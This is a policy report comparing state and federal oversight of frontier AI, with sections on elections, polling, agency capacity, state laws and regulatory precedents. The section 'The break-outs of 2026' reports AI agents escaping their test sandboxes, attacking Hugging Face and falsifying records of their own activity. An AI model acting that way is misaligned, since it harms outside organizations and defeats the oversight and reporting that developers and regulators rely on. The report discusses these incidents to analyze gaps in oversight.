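Gerrymandering can protect a party even from voters who are paying attention. In *Countermajoritarian Legislatures*, Seifter (2021) found hundreds of cases in the modern era in which the party with less support among a state's voters controlled a legislative chamber. In Wisconsin in 2018, Democrats won about 53% of the vote for the state assembly but only 36 of its 99 seats. Gerrymandering was one cause and geography was another, since Democratic voters cluster in cities and the party therefore wins a few districts by huge margins and narrowly loses many others.

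State legislatures draw most congressional districts, so gerrymandering also affects federal elections. Before the 2026 midterms, President Trump persuaded eight Republican-led states to redraw their congressional maps, as AP's *Democrats win full control of more state governments and the Texas House* reports. The plan backfired, and Republicans failed to win most of the Democratic seats they had targeted.

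Statewide elections can't be gerrymandered. Seifter points out that states choose their governors, and usually their top judges, by a simple statewide vote, with no electoral college and no judges appointed for life. She considers the legislature the least majoritarian branch of nearly every state government. At the federal level, the Senate, the Electoral College and the courts all depart from majority rule. Wyoming has as many senators as California, with about one sixty-seventh of the population. The 21 smallest states together have fewer residents than California, but their 42 senators would be enough to block most bills with a filibuster. Those senators belong to both parties and rarely vote together, so this is an extreme case, but Evans (2024), in *Senate Countermajoritarianism*, traces some of the Senate's actual departures from majority rule since 1789 to the equal representation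 of states.

*The Democracy Principle in State Constitutions* (Bulman-Pozen and Seifter, 2021) argues more broadly that state constitutions are committed to majority rule, political equality and popular control of government, much more explicitly than the federal Constitution. About half the states, including California, let citizens put a proposed law or constitutional amendment on the ballot, which nobody can do nationally. New York doesn't allow this, and Illinois allows it only for changes to the structure and procedures of its legislature.

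In 2020, Californians used a ballot initiative, Proposition 24, to strengthen the state's privacy law and create an agency to enforce it. In the same election, they approved Proposition 22, which exempted Uber, Lyft and similar companies from a law that would have made their drivers employees. The companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign. An initiative could give California the power to test frontier models, but developers could also use one to weaken SB 53.

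Californians can also recall a governor or attorney general before the term ends, as they did with Governor Gray Davis in 2003. Voters have no such power over a president or a member of Congress.

### What the public wants on AI

More Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI than think it has done too much, though the gap varies between polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, 68% said "too little", as did 58% of Republicans. In a June poll of 2,585 people for The Center Square (2026), a news site, 45% said there was too little regulation and 13% said there was too much. Part of the difference is that almost a fifth of the people in that poll chose none of the three answers,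 compared with 1% in Annenberg's.

Unlike Shark, the public prefers federal over state leadership on AI regulation. In February and March, Annenberg asked 1,330 adults whether "the federal government" or "state governments" should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure. Supporters of both parties favored the federal government by a wide margin.

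State governments do much better when a poll lists Congress and the president separately. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. The technology industry, which Annenberg hadn't offered as an answer, drew 28%, so the two polls aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that many people who want federal leadership don't have in mind the president, who directs most federal oversight today.

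People can want the federal government to lead on AI without wanting it to block state laws. In a Fox News poll of registered voters that Balara (2026) reported in May, 51% thought the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for AI and 39% thought the states should. Polls on preemption often come from groups with a position on it. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption, commissioned a YouGov poll in 2025 in which people opposed blocking state AI laws by about three to one. A poll with a neutral sponsor might have shown a smaller margin.

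Party loyalty affects these answers too. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reported that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the US government's ability to regulate AI. The gap could easily reverse if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

### The November 2026 midterms

On November 3, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Before the election, Republicans controlled 28 state legislatures and Democrats 18, but Democrats are now likely to lead by 24 to 22, according to NPR's *Midterm voters ended the long-running GOP dominance in state legislatures* (2026). Democrats also took full control of state government in Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota,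 Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

Wisconsin shows that a legislature can become more responsive to voters. The state supreme court struck down the state's legislative maps in 2023, and in November Democrats won both chambers for the first time in 16 years.

AI played a part in the campaign, mostly through data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Voters called many other issues major too, though, including government corruption, which about nine in ten described that way in the exit poll by CBS News (2026). When voters in that poll had to choose the single most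 important issue, the economy came first.

A vote against data centers is also a poor guide to what someone thinks about frontier models. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that 65% of 1,000 adults polled in August opposed having a data center in their community. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, and 13% distrust of AI or its industry. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centers, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio. People can evidently use state and local elections to control the visible parts of the AI industry, but they were not voting on incident reports.

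Most of the swing in the states had little to do with state policy. Chaz Nuttycombe, who runs the election-tracking group State Navigate, attributed 80% to 85% of it to the economy and dissatisfaction with the president, according to Blaze News' *Democrats' state-level takeover is staggering* (2026). The estimate is rough but fits Rogers's findings well. A Republican legislator who had defied the White House over a frontier AI bill could have lost along with those who gave in.

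### What Democrats have promised for January

When the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, incoming committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas and call hearings without the president's consent. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The developers could refuse that request, but a subpoena in January would be much harder to refuse.

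Some of the scrutiny will fall on officials who have overseen frontier models. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects promises by lawmakers, including Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, to investigate Nvidia and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. That inquiry is mainly about chip sales to China. But the public has never seen the evidence behind Lutnick's order against Anthropic's models, and the committees could also ask him for it.

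National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* predicts that if the administration resists, investigators will turn to private companies, which have more to lose by refusing. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft of the White House's unpublished framework for early access to models, and could tell a committee what was in it.

Passing a law will be much harder than holding a hearing. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. To overcome a filibuster, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators. To override a Trump veto, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member voted. Democrats are also divided. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming chairs have lobbied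 against a special House committee on AI because it would take business away from their own committees.

### Which offices voters can reward or punish

Governors are probably the easiest officials for voters to judge on frontier AI. Signing or vetoing a bill is one person's decision, whereas responsibility for a weak bill in a legislature may be spread over dozens of amendments and votes. Warshaw found that voters punish extreme governors much more than extreme legislators. Voters also sometimes cross party lines when choosing a governor. Kansas and Vermont, which reliably support opposite parties for president, have both elected governors from the party they reject in presidential elections.

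Voters can attribute a lawsuit against a developer to a state attorney general as easily as they can attribute a veto to a governor, but attorneys general get less attention, and voters may have to wait a long time to respond. Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, after Californians had voted for attorney general on November 3. Unless they organize a recall, Californians won't vote on the office again until 2030. It's also hard for a Republican to win any statewide office in California, so a Democratic incumbent's most serious challenger is usually another Democrat.

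The president is better known than any governor and answers to the whole country. But voters also choose a president based on wars, prices and immigration, and Trump can't constitutionally run for another term. Voters who dislike his AI policy can punish only his party, as they may have done in November. That matters because a change of majority in Congress brings in committee chairs who want to investigate him. For most Americans, who can't vote in California, New York or Illinois, electing a different Congress is the most practical way to get answers about frontier AI before 2028.

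Voters have the least control over state legislators, whom most voters can't name, and over the appointed federal officials who make many of the important decisions, such as Lutnick and the NSA's director. Only the president, or Congress through impeachment, can remove either official.

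## Who has the knowledge, staff and reach to do the job?

Being able to replace an overseer does voters little good if the overseer can't understand a frontier model or act on a warning about one. In the United States, technical knowledge and legal power are largely held by different institutions. CAISI's scientists test models before release, but they can't make a developer do anything. State attorneys general can demand documents and sue, but they have few technical experts and see little classified intelligence.

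### Budgets and staff

CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, got $10 million from Congress for fiscal year 2026. It got the same in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, got $1.85 billion from Congress, as a group of House members noted in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

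With a loan from a federal technology fund, CAISI had about $15 million for the year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that its British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI could use more resources, because the experts it needs can easily earn more at a private company. The House Science Committee has unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

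CAISI has some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But its leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, is filling in (Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*).

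Two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That might bring CAISI money and attention, though critics fear the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry.

The NSA's budget and staff size are classified. The government publishes only a total for all the intelligence agencies, so the public can't tell how many people work on the classified benchmark for frontier models. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency that helps run the same process, had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in April than in January 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting $707 million from its budget, according to MeriTalk.

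California's proposed staffing and funding for this work are small. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) reports that for 2026–27 the governor proposed two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services to carry out SB 53, and eight positions and $2.2 million for the attorney general. The amount for the Office of Emergency Services is slightly less than the three positions and $668,000 the agenda lists for helping cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations.

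The two people working on SB 53 at the Office of Emergency Services can call on colleagues, since the office has 1,914 positions and runs the state's cybersecurity center. But most of the law's staff are in the attorney general's department. An early draft of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, whose department then estimated that it needed eight people to review them, investigate and sue (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025)). Legislators later moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general still requested eight people.

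The office has a discouraging record on another technical project, a digital replacement for the state's 911 system. It expected to finish by 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. Committee staff found that its updates to the legislature had left out or understated serious problems. A telephone network is very different from a language model, but legislators will depend on the same office's account of confidential AI incidents.

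New York has set aside more, with $10.4 million budgeted for computer systems and staff to implement the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The state's new AI oversight office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), got its first full-time employee only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). He is Mark Gilman, formerly the top lawyer at an AI compliance company. The state hasn't said how large the office will be. In November Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

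The California and New York figures total about $13 million, not far below CAISI's $15 million. But the states' money pays mainly for lawyers, administrators and filing systems, while CAISI's pays for people who can test a model.

### Who can see what, and who can insist

Money matters less if the law gives an office no powers. The table compares what information each body can get and what it can force a developer to do.

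| Body | Unreleased models | Classified threat information | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests them if the developer agrees | Can get it from other federal agencies | None |
| NSA | Up to 30 days with covered models, if the developer agrees | Collects much of it | None under the June 2026 security order |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Gets summaries of developers' own risk assessments | Only what federal agencies share | None under SB 53 |
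| California attorney general | Can subpoena records about them | Only what federal agencies share | Subpoenas and lawsuits |
| New York's DIGIT | Gets developers' reports from January | Only what federal agencies share | Can write binding rules, which the attorney general enforces |

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau isn't in the table because it doesn't test models, but it has the strongest power anyone has yet used on a frontier developer. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June showed that testers may matter little when officials use that power. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence. The decision was made outside CAISI, where senior officials and business leaders with access to the president argued it out.

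The British institute seems to get more from its testing than CAISI. OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported any vulnerabilities it found privately.

The NSA's problem is instead that nobody with comparable skills checks its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, and take no money from the developers they would assess. This would add time to a 30-day process but provide a second expert opinion inside the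 classified system.

### The break-outs of 2026

State and federal institutions both faced a practical test in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were evaluating got out of their test environments and into the systems of outside organizations.

Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known attack, was the first to tell the public. It disclosed on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI said it had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities but did not say whom it told or when, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

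No frontier AI law required OpenAI to report the attack, if California's reading of its own law is right. A deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local). New York's and Illinois's laws weren't yet in force, and they might not have required a report anyway, because all three laws define a critical safety incident identically.

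Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or enormous damage, which rules them out. The fourth covers deceptive models, and Arnold and Llerena break it into three questions:

- **Did the models deceive their developer to get around its controls?** Perhaps, but in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Did it happen outside a test meant to provoke that behavior?** Arguably yes, since the test measured hacking skill, not deception. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly and thinks it covers the test.
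- **Did it show a materially increased risk of catastrophe?** This is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

The evidence for the first answer got stronger after the state took its position. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had falsified some records of their own activity. The Office of Emergency Services still told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a defensible reading of the third question, but a law meant to warn the state about dangerous models shouldn't depend on an argument about that question.

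The state would have learned very little from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. OpenAI's voluntary account was more informative. The company published it five days after Hugging Face spoke up, whereas SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report.

But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses what to leave out. OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators got records covering only June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident in May, involving a German website, that the company hadn't disclosed.

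Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the legislator in charge of the subject couldn't tell seven months after the law took effect, ordinary voters could hardly have known.

State attorneys general reacted faster than the offices set up to receive reports. On August 3, Iowa's Brenna Bird led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They told the company to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it could control them. On August 24, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI's records under its ordinary law against deceptive business practices (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Neither Iowa nor Alabama has a frontier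 AI law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had leverage from a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when he accepted its restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico). His investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack led to the lawsuit he filed in November. Other states can't count on having a similar agreement.

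The federal response was milder. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records and got little. In September President Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing", which led to the voluntary accord. The Associated Press reports that CAISI kept a low profile. In June the Commerce Department had forced a model off the market because researchers had found a way around its safeguards, but no comparable order followed when models attacked a company. Export controls may have seemed a poor fit, since one of the OpenAI models was unreleased and the damage happened during a test. If so, the government's strongest power is better suited to controlling the release of models than their testing, the stage at which these models escaped.

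### What only Washington can do

The federal government still has knowledge that states can't get. To check whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know which details are both secret and correct, and the Department of Energy employs people with the clearance to know this. The NSA learns how foreign hackers work by spying on them. Arnold and Llerena favor stronger reporting laws but accept that states will often lack the "resources, expertise, and political legitimacy" to handle national security.

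The federal government also controls foreign policy and exports. A state can fine a developer that lets a foreign government steal its model weights, but it can't impose sanctions on the thieves or stop chips from reaching them. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, so federal officials would have to negotiate and enforce any agreement between the United States and China to limit training.

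A federal office could get useful information through diplomacy, even without a treaty. The European Union's AI Act lets European regulators share confidential material with countries that sign a suitable agreement, and CAISI already has a memorandum with its British counterpart on research and testing. The office could combine what those governments learn with American intelligence. Some state laws, by contrast, restrict officials from sharing what developers tell them about the internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena consider internal use perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

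These are strong reasons for federal involvement in testing and emergencies, but weaker reasons for a federal monopoly, because no one needs a security clearance to read a published safety framework or sue a company for breaking it. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, also questions whether federal agencies currently have enough expertise and coordination, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

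### What do differing state rules cost?

The economic argument for federal control is that a national company shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

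Most of that, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, starts with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That comes to about $660 billion in the final year. He takes 17.3% of each year's gain, the usual federal share of GDP, and adds up the ten years.

The 1.5% is the forecast effect of AI as a whole, as Knowledge at Wharton makes clear, but Wagener credits all of it to preemption. That would be right only if, without preemption, state laws wiped out AI's entire contribution to growth.

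The other $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that preemption would increase contractors' use of AI by 20%. Multiplying the two gives 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion in contracts over a decade is $39 billion. He gives no evidence for the 20%. But if it's right, and preemption also accounts for a fifth of AI's effect on growth, the tax figure falls from $561 billion to about $112 billion. If preemption accounts for a hundredth, the tax figure falls to less than $6 billion.

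Wagener's own estimates also vary widely. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. That estimate included more contract savings ($65 billion), because he had assumed a bigger boost to productivity, and less tax revenue ($204 billion), because he had used a different growth forecast.

The estimate also provides almost no information about frontier laws. Its count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 uses data from July 10 of that year, before any of the three frontier laws existed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a figure built on CCIA's own assumptions can persuade a Democratic House.

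CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a better case on a panel on December 1. He gave the example of states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information that could be used to do it. A company can't solve that problem by following the strictest rule. He also worries that small businesses will leave states where compliance is too hard. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a figure showing that 65% of small businesses are concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws.

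Those complaints are about AI laws in general. The heaviest duties in the frontier laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a small business that uses a chatbot doesn't have to write a safety framework.

### How different are the three frontier laws?

The California, New York and Illinois laws share thresholds and much the same definitions. New York and Illinois differ from California mainly in having a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations, and only Illinois requires a yearly audit. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep a current filing with the state on their ownership and business, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

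A developer can comply with all three laws at once, even though New York's is, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* puts it, "another unique state standard". It could publish one framework, report every incident within 72 hours, hire one auditor and fill in two registration forms. For companies of this size, the added cost of the second and third laws should be modest.

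The cost could grow as states add requirements. New York's office can write its own rules, and California is considering a 48-hour deadline and licensed outside testers. Virginia is studying a system of independent verifiers, and Utah's Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill. Extra forms are a nuisance, but delays could be expensive if several states each made developers wait for that state's testers before releasing a model. CCIA's argument would then be much stronger than it is against today's laws.

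### How states can make up for what they lack

States' main practical advantage is that they have acted. Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI statute, and at the December panel neither Fiefia nor Butler expected one within a year. Fiefia objected in particular to proposals that would block state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

A state legislature can also correct its mistakes fairly quickly. California's SB 53 failed to cover the break-outs in July. By August OpenAI was asking the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A state panel had recommended changes by November, and legislators could vote on them in 2027. Still, taking a year or more to fix a failure is slow for this technology. New York should be able to act faster because it has the power to write rules, provided that DIGIT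 hires people with the expertise to write them.

States don't need to employ many scientists if they can make developers pay for outside auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will use third-party monitors (CalMatters). The investigation of OpenAI's agents shows why a promise isn't enough, since the company chose which days the investigators could study and which questions they could ask. An auditor with a legal right to the records could have asked what OpenAI knew in May.

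Schruers raises a harder objection, that lawmakers must first decide what an audit measures and against what standard. Otherwise, a state could end up with expensive reports showing only that the company followed its own plan. The state also needs staff who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, and two positions at the Office of Emergency Services are very few for that.

Sharing confidential safety reports would let states do more with the same money. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's office is well placed to try this because it is part of the state's financial regulator. An attorney general in a state with no AI staff could then learn about an incident from New York instead of from the news.

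## What happened when other risky industries were overseen by both levels?

State and federal officials have shared oversight of nuclear power, mortgage lending, car emissions and insurance for decades. These cases make useful comparisons because lawmakers and regulators divided authority between the two levels differently in each.

| Industry | Federal role | State role |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Controls radiation safety at reactors | Decide whether a plant is needed and affordable; license most smaller users of radioactive material |
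| Mortgage lending, 2004–2010 | Supervised national banks and exempted them from most state lending laws | Regulated many other lenders |
| Car emissions | Sets national standards and rules on California's requests for stricter ones | California can seek stricter standards, and other states can copy them |
| Insurance | Plays a small part | Regulate companies, prices and policies |

### Nuclear power

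Nuclear power is the closest parallel to frontier AI in technical danger and secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors under federal license. It also made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping it safe, and those two jobs soon conflicted.

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. According to a history by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, asked for the report. The AEC refused to release it because it was an internal document, then approved construction by three votes to one. Part of the reactor's core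 melted in 1966, but the public wasn't harmed.

Congress had been angry too, because the commission would show the report to Congress's atomic energy committee only in confidence. In 1957 Congress made the advisers' reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. The commission disliked these changes but accepted them because the same bill gave reactor owners the accident insurance that the commission wanted them to have. Congress was able to make the process more open because it could offer the commission something in return, which Michigan couldn't.

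States had little legal power over nuclear safety but sometimes spotted problems that federal officials had played down. In 1969 Minnesota ordered a new nuclear plant to keep its radioactive releases to about 3% of the federal limit. Most plants already released less than that. A federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's rule in 1971, holding that Congress had left no room for state limits on radiation from reactors. But the commission had already proposed, in June of that year, cutting its own limits by a factor of about 100. Two scientists at a federally funded laboratory had also attacked the old limits, so Minnesota was not the only source of pressure for the change.

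In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission announced a plan to bury nuclear waste in an old Kansas salt mine, though it had not studied the site thoroughly. The state geologist objected, and by 1972 the objectors had been proved right. Around the same time, small-scale tests suggested that a reactor's emergency cooling system might fail. The tests simulated a real reactor poorly, but the commission tried to hide the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in separate agencies, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its safety work to the NRC.

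States kept their traditional power over electricity. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until federal officials had approved a permanent way to dispose of the waste. Utilities argued that the ban was really a safety regulation. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted California's explanation that it was worried about cost, since reactors with nowhere to put their waste might have to shut down (*Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, 1983). The ban was still in force forty years later (Heflin, *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, 2023).

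This way of dividing power can make legislators less honest. A state may block a nuclear plant for being too expensive but not for being too dangerous, so legislators worried about radiation have a reason to talk about money instead. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down two Vermont laws that would have let the legislature close a nuclear plant. According to Heflin, the judges found that legislators had made misleading statements to hide their safety concerns. Voters can hardly judge a decision when the law discourages their representatives from giving the real reason for it.

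People harmed by radiation can still sue under state law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety didn't bar punitive damages against a nuclear company under state law. A jury applying state law can therefore punish a company for carelessness that state regulators had no power to prevent.

Under agreements with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 40 "Agreement States" license and inspect most users of smaller radioactive sources, such as hospitals and factories. In March 2026 they oversaw 14,916 of the country's 16,740 licenses, or 89%, according to the NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses in the National Materials Program* (2026). To become an Agreement State, which typically takes about four years, a state must show that its program is adequate and compatible with the federal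 one. The NRC then reviews the program periodically. It also keeps control of reactors, exports and anything involving national defense.

The record of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how much capacity a federal regulator can build. It typically keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the country has had no serious accident since Three Mile Island in 1979. But its independence has proved fragile. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, the first time a president had fired an NRC commissioner. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that more than 400 people have left the agency since Trump took office. It also quotes an Energy Department official telling colleagues, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

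Other safeguards have also weakened. An internal NRC document proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40% (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). The Energy Department, which is overseeing tests of new reactor designs, rewrote its safety rules and showed them to companies, but didn't publish them until a month after NPR revealed their existence (Brumfiel, 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*).

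The administration's supporters reply that the NRC had become far too slow, and the United States has completed only three reactors in the past 25 years. High construction costs are another explanation for the low number. The agency's chair, Ho Nieh, argues that rising demand for power requires faster licensing and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn that any single national regulator can become a bottleneck for new technology.

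States can't set stricter safety limits for reactors than the federal government's, even if they think the new federal approach is too lax. State energy agencies in Oregon and New York could only object when the NRC decided to let companies reuse test data from military and Energy Department projects. Some critics feared that outsiders couldn't check much of the data because it would be classified. The NRC answered that it would still review every application independently, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports.

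That leaves Congress as the main check. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September gave the NRC 15 days to justify its changes and identify who had approved its 27 new rulemakings.

### Mortgage lending

In 1994 Congress restricted some high-cost mortgages. North Carolina went further in 1999 with a law against predatory mortgages, which had high fees, penalties for paying early, or payments that borrowers couldn't afford. Georgia and other states followed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, thought that differing state laws were interfering with a national business. In January 2004 it issued a rule that exempted national banks and their subsidiaries from most of those laws.

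The OCC's rule overrode the state laws but barred national banks from making loans based mainly on what they could get by seizing the house. Its authorization was weak, because the OCC relied on a banking statute from 1864 and Congress hadn't voted on whether to override the new state laws. Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, later wrote that the attorneys general and banking superintendents of all fifty states had fought the rule.

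Economists could measure the effects because the rule changed the law for some lenders and not others. In *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani compared lending before and after 2004 in counties where national banks had a large share of the market and counties where they had a small one, in states with and without predatory-lending laws. Another nationwide cause, such as low interest rates, should have increased lending in all these groups.

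"Credit-Induced Boom and Bust" estimated that exempting national banks from state predatory lending laws increased annual lending by 11% from 2004 to 2006. That added 3.3% to annual growth in house prices and 2.2% to employment in local businesses such as shops and restaurants. Fewer borrowers fell behind on their payments during the boom, presumably because rising prices made it easy to refinance or sell. After 2006 more of them fell behind, and lending, prices and employment all dropped sharply. An official who reviewed the policy in 2005 might have concluded that it was working.

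Di Maggio, Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that exempted banks made more loans with penalties for early repayment, and that competing lenders still bound by the state laws responded by offering other risky kinds of mortgage. Lei Ding and colleagues (2012) found that defaults rose more on some of the exempted banks' loans than on comparable loans from lenders that were not exempt.

It is much more doubtful that preemption was a major cause of the financial crisis. John Dugan, who ran the OCC from 2005, pointed out that national banks and their subsidiaries had made only about a tenth of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) in 2006. Many of the worst lenders were state-supervised mortgage companies such as New Century. Illinois's attorney general, Lisa Madigan, put the share at almost 32%, but she included federal savings institutions, which a different agency had exempted.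 Even on her figures, about two-thirds of subprime loans came from other lenders. The evidence suggests that preemption made lending riskier, but that a crisis would probably have happened without it.

The OCC had more examiners and expertise than any state banking department, so it should have done well on capacity. Independence was the bigger problem. Banks fund the OCC through fees based on their size, and they can choose between state and federal charters. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both moved their main American banks to national charters in 2004. They may have had other reasons, but an agency whose revenue depends on which charter banks choose has an incentive to accommodate them.

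State attorneys general were more willing to act, though often late. They won $484 million from the lender Household in 2002 and $325 million from Ameriquest in 2006, when the housing boom was nearly over. In 2009 the Supreme Court restored some of their power to sue national banks. Congress corrected the 2004 rule only in 2010, after the financial crisis. It narrowed the OCC's power to override state law, ended the exemption for banks' subsidiaries and created a separate consumer agency.

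### Car emissions

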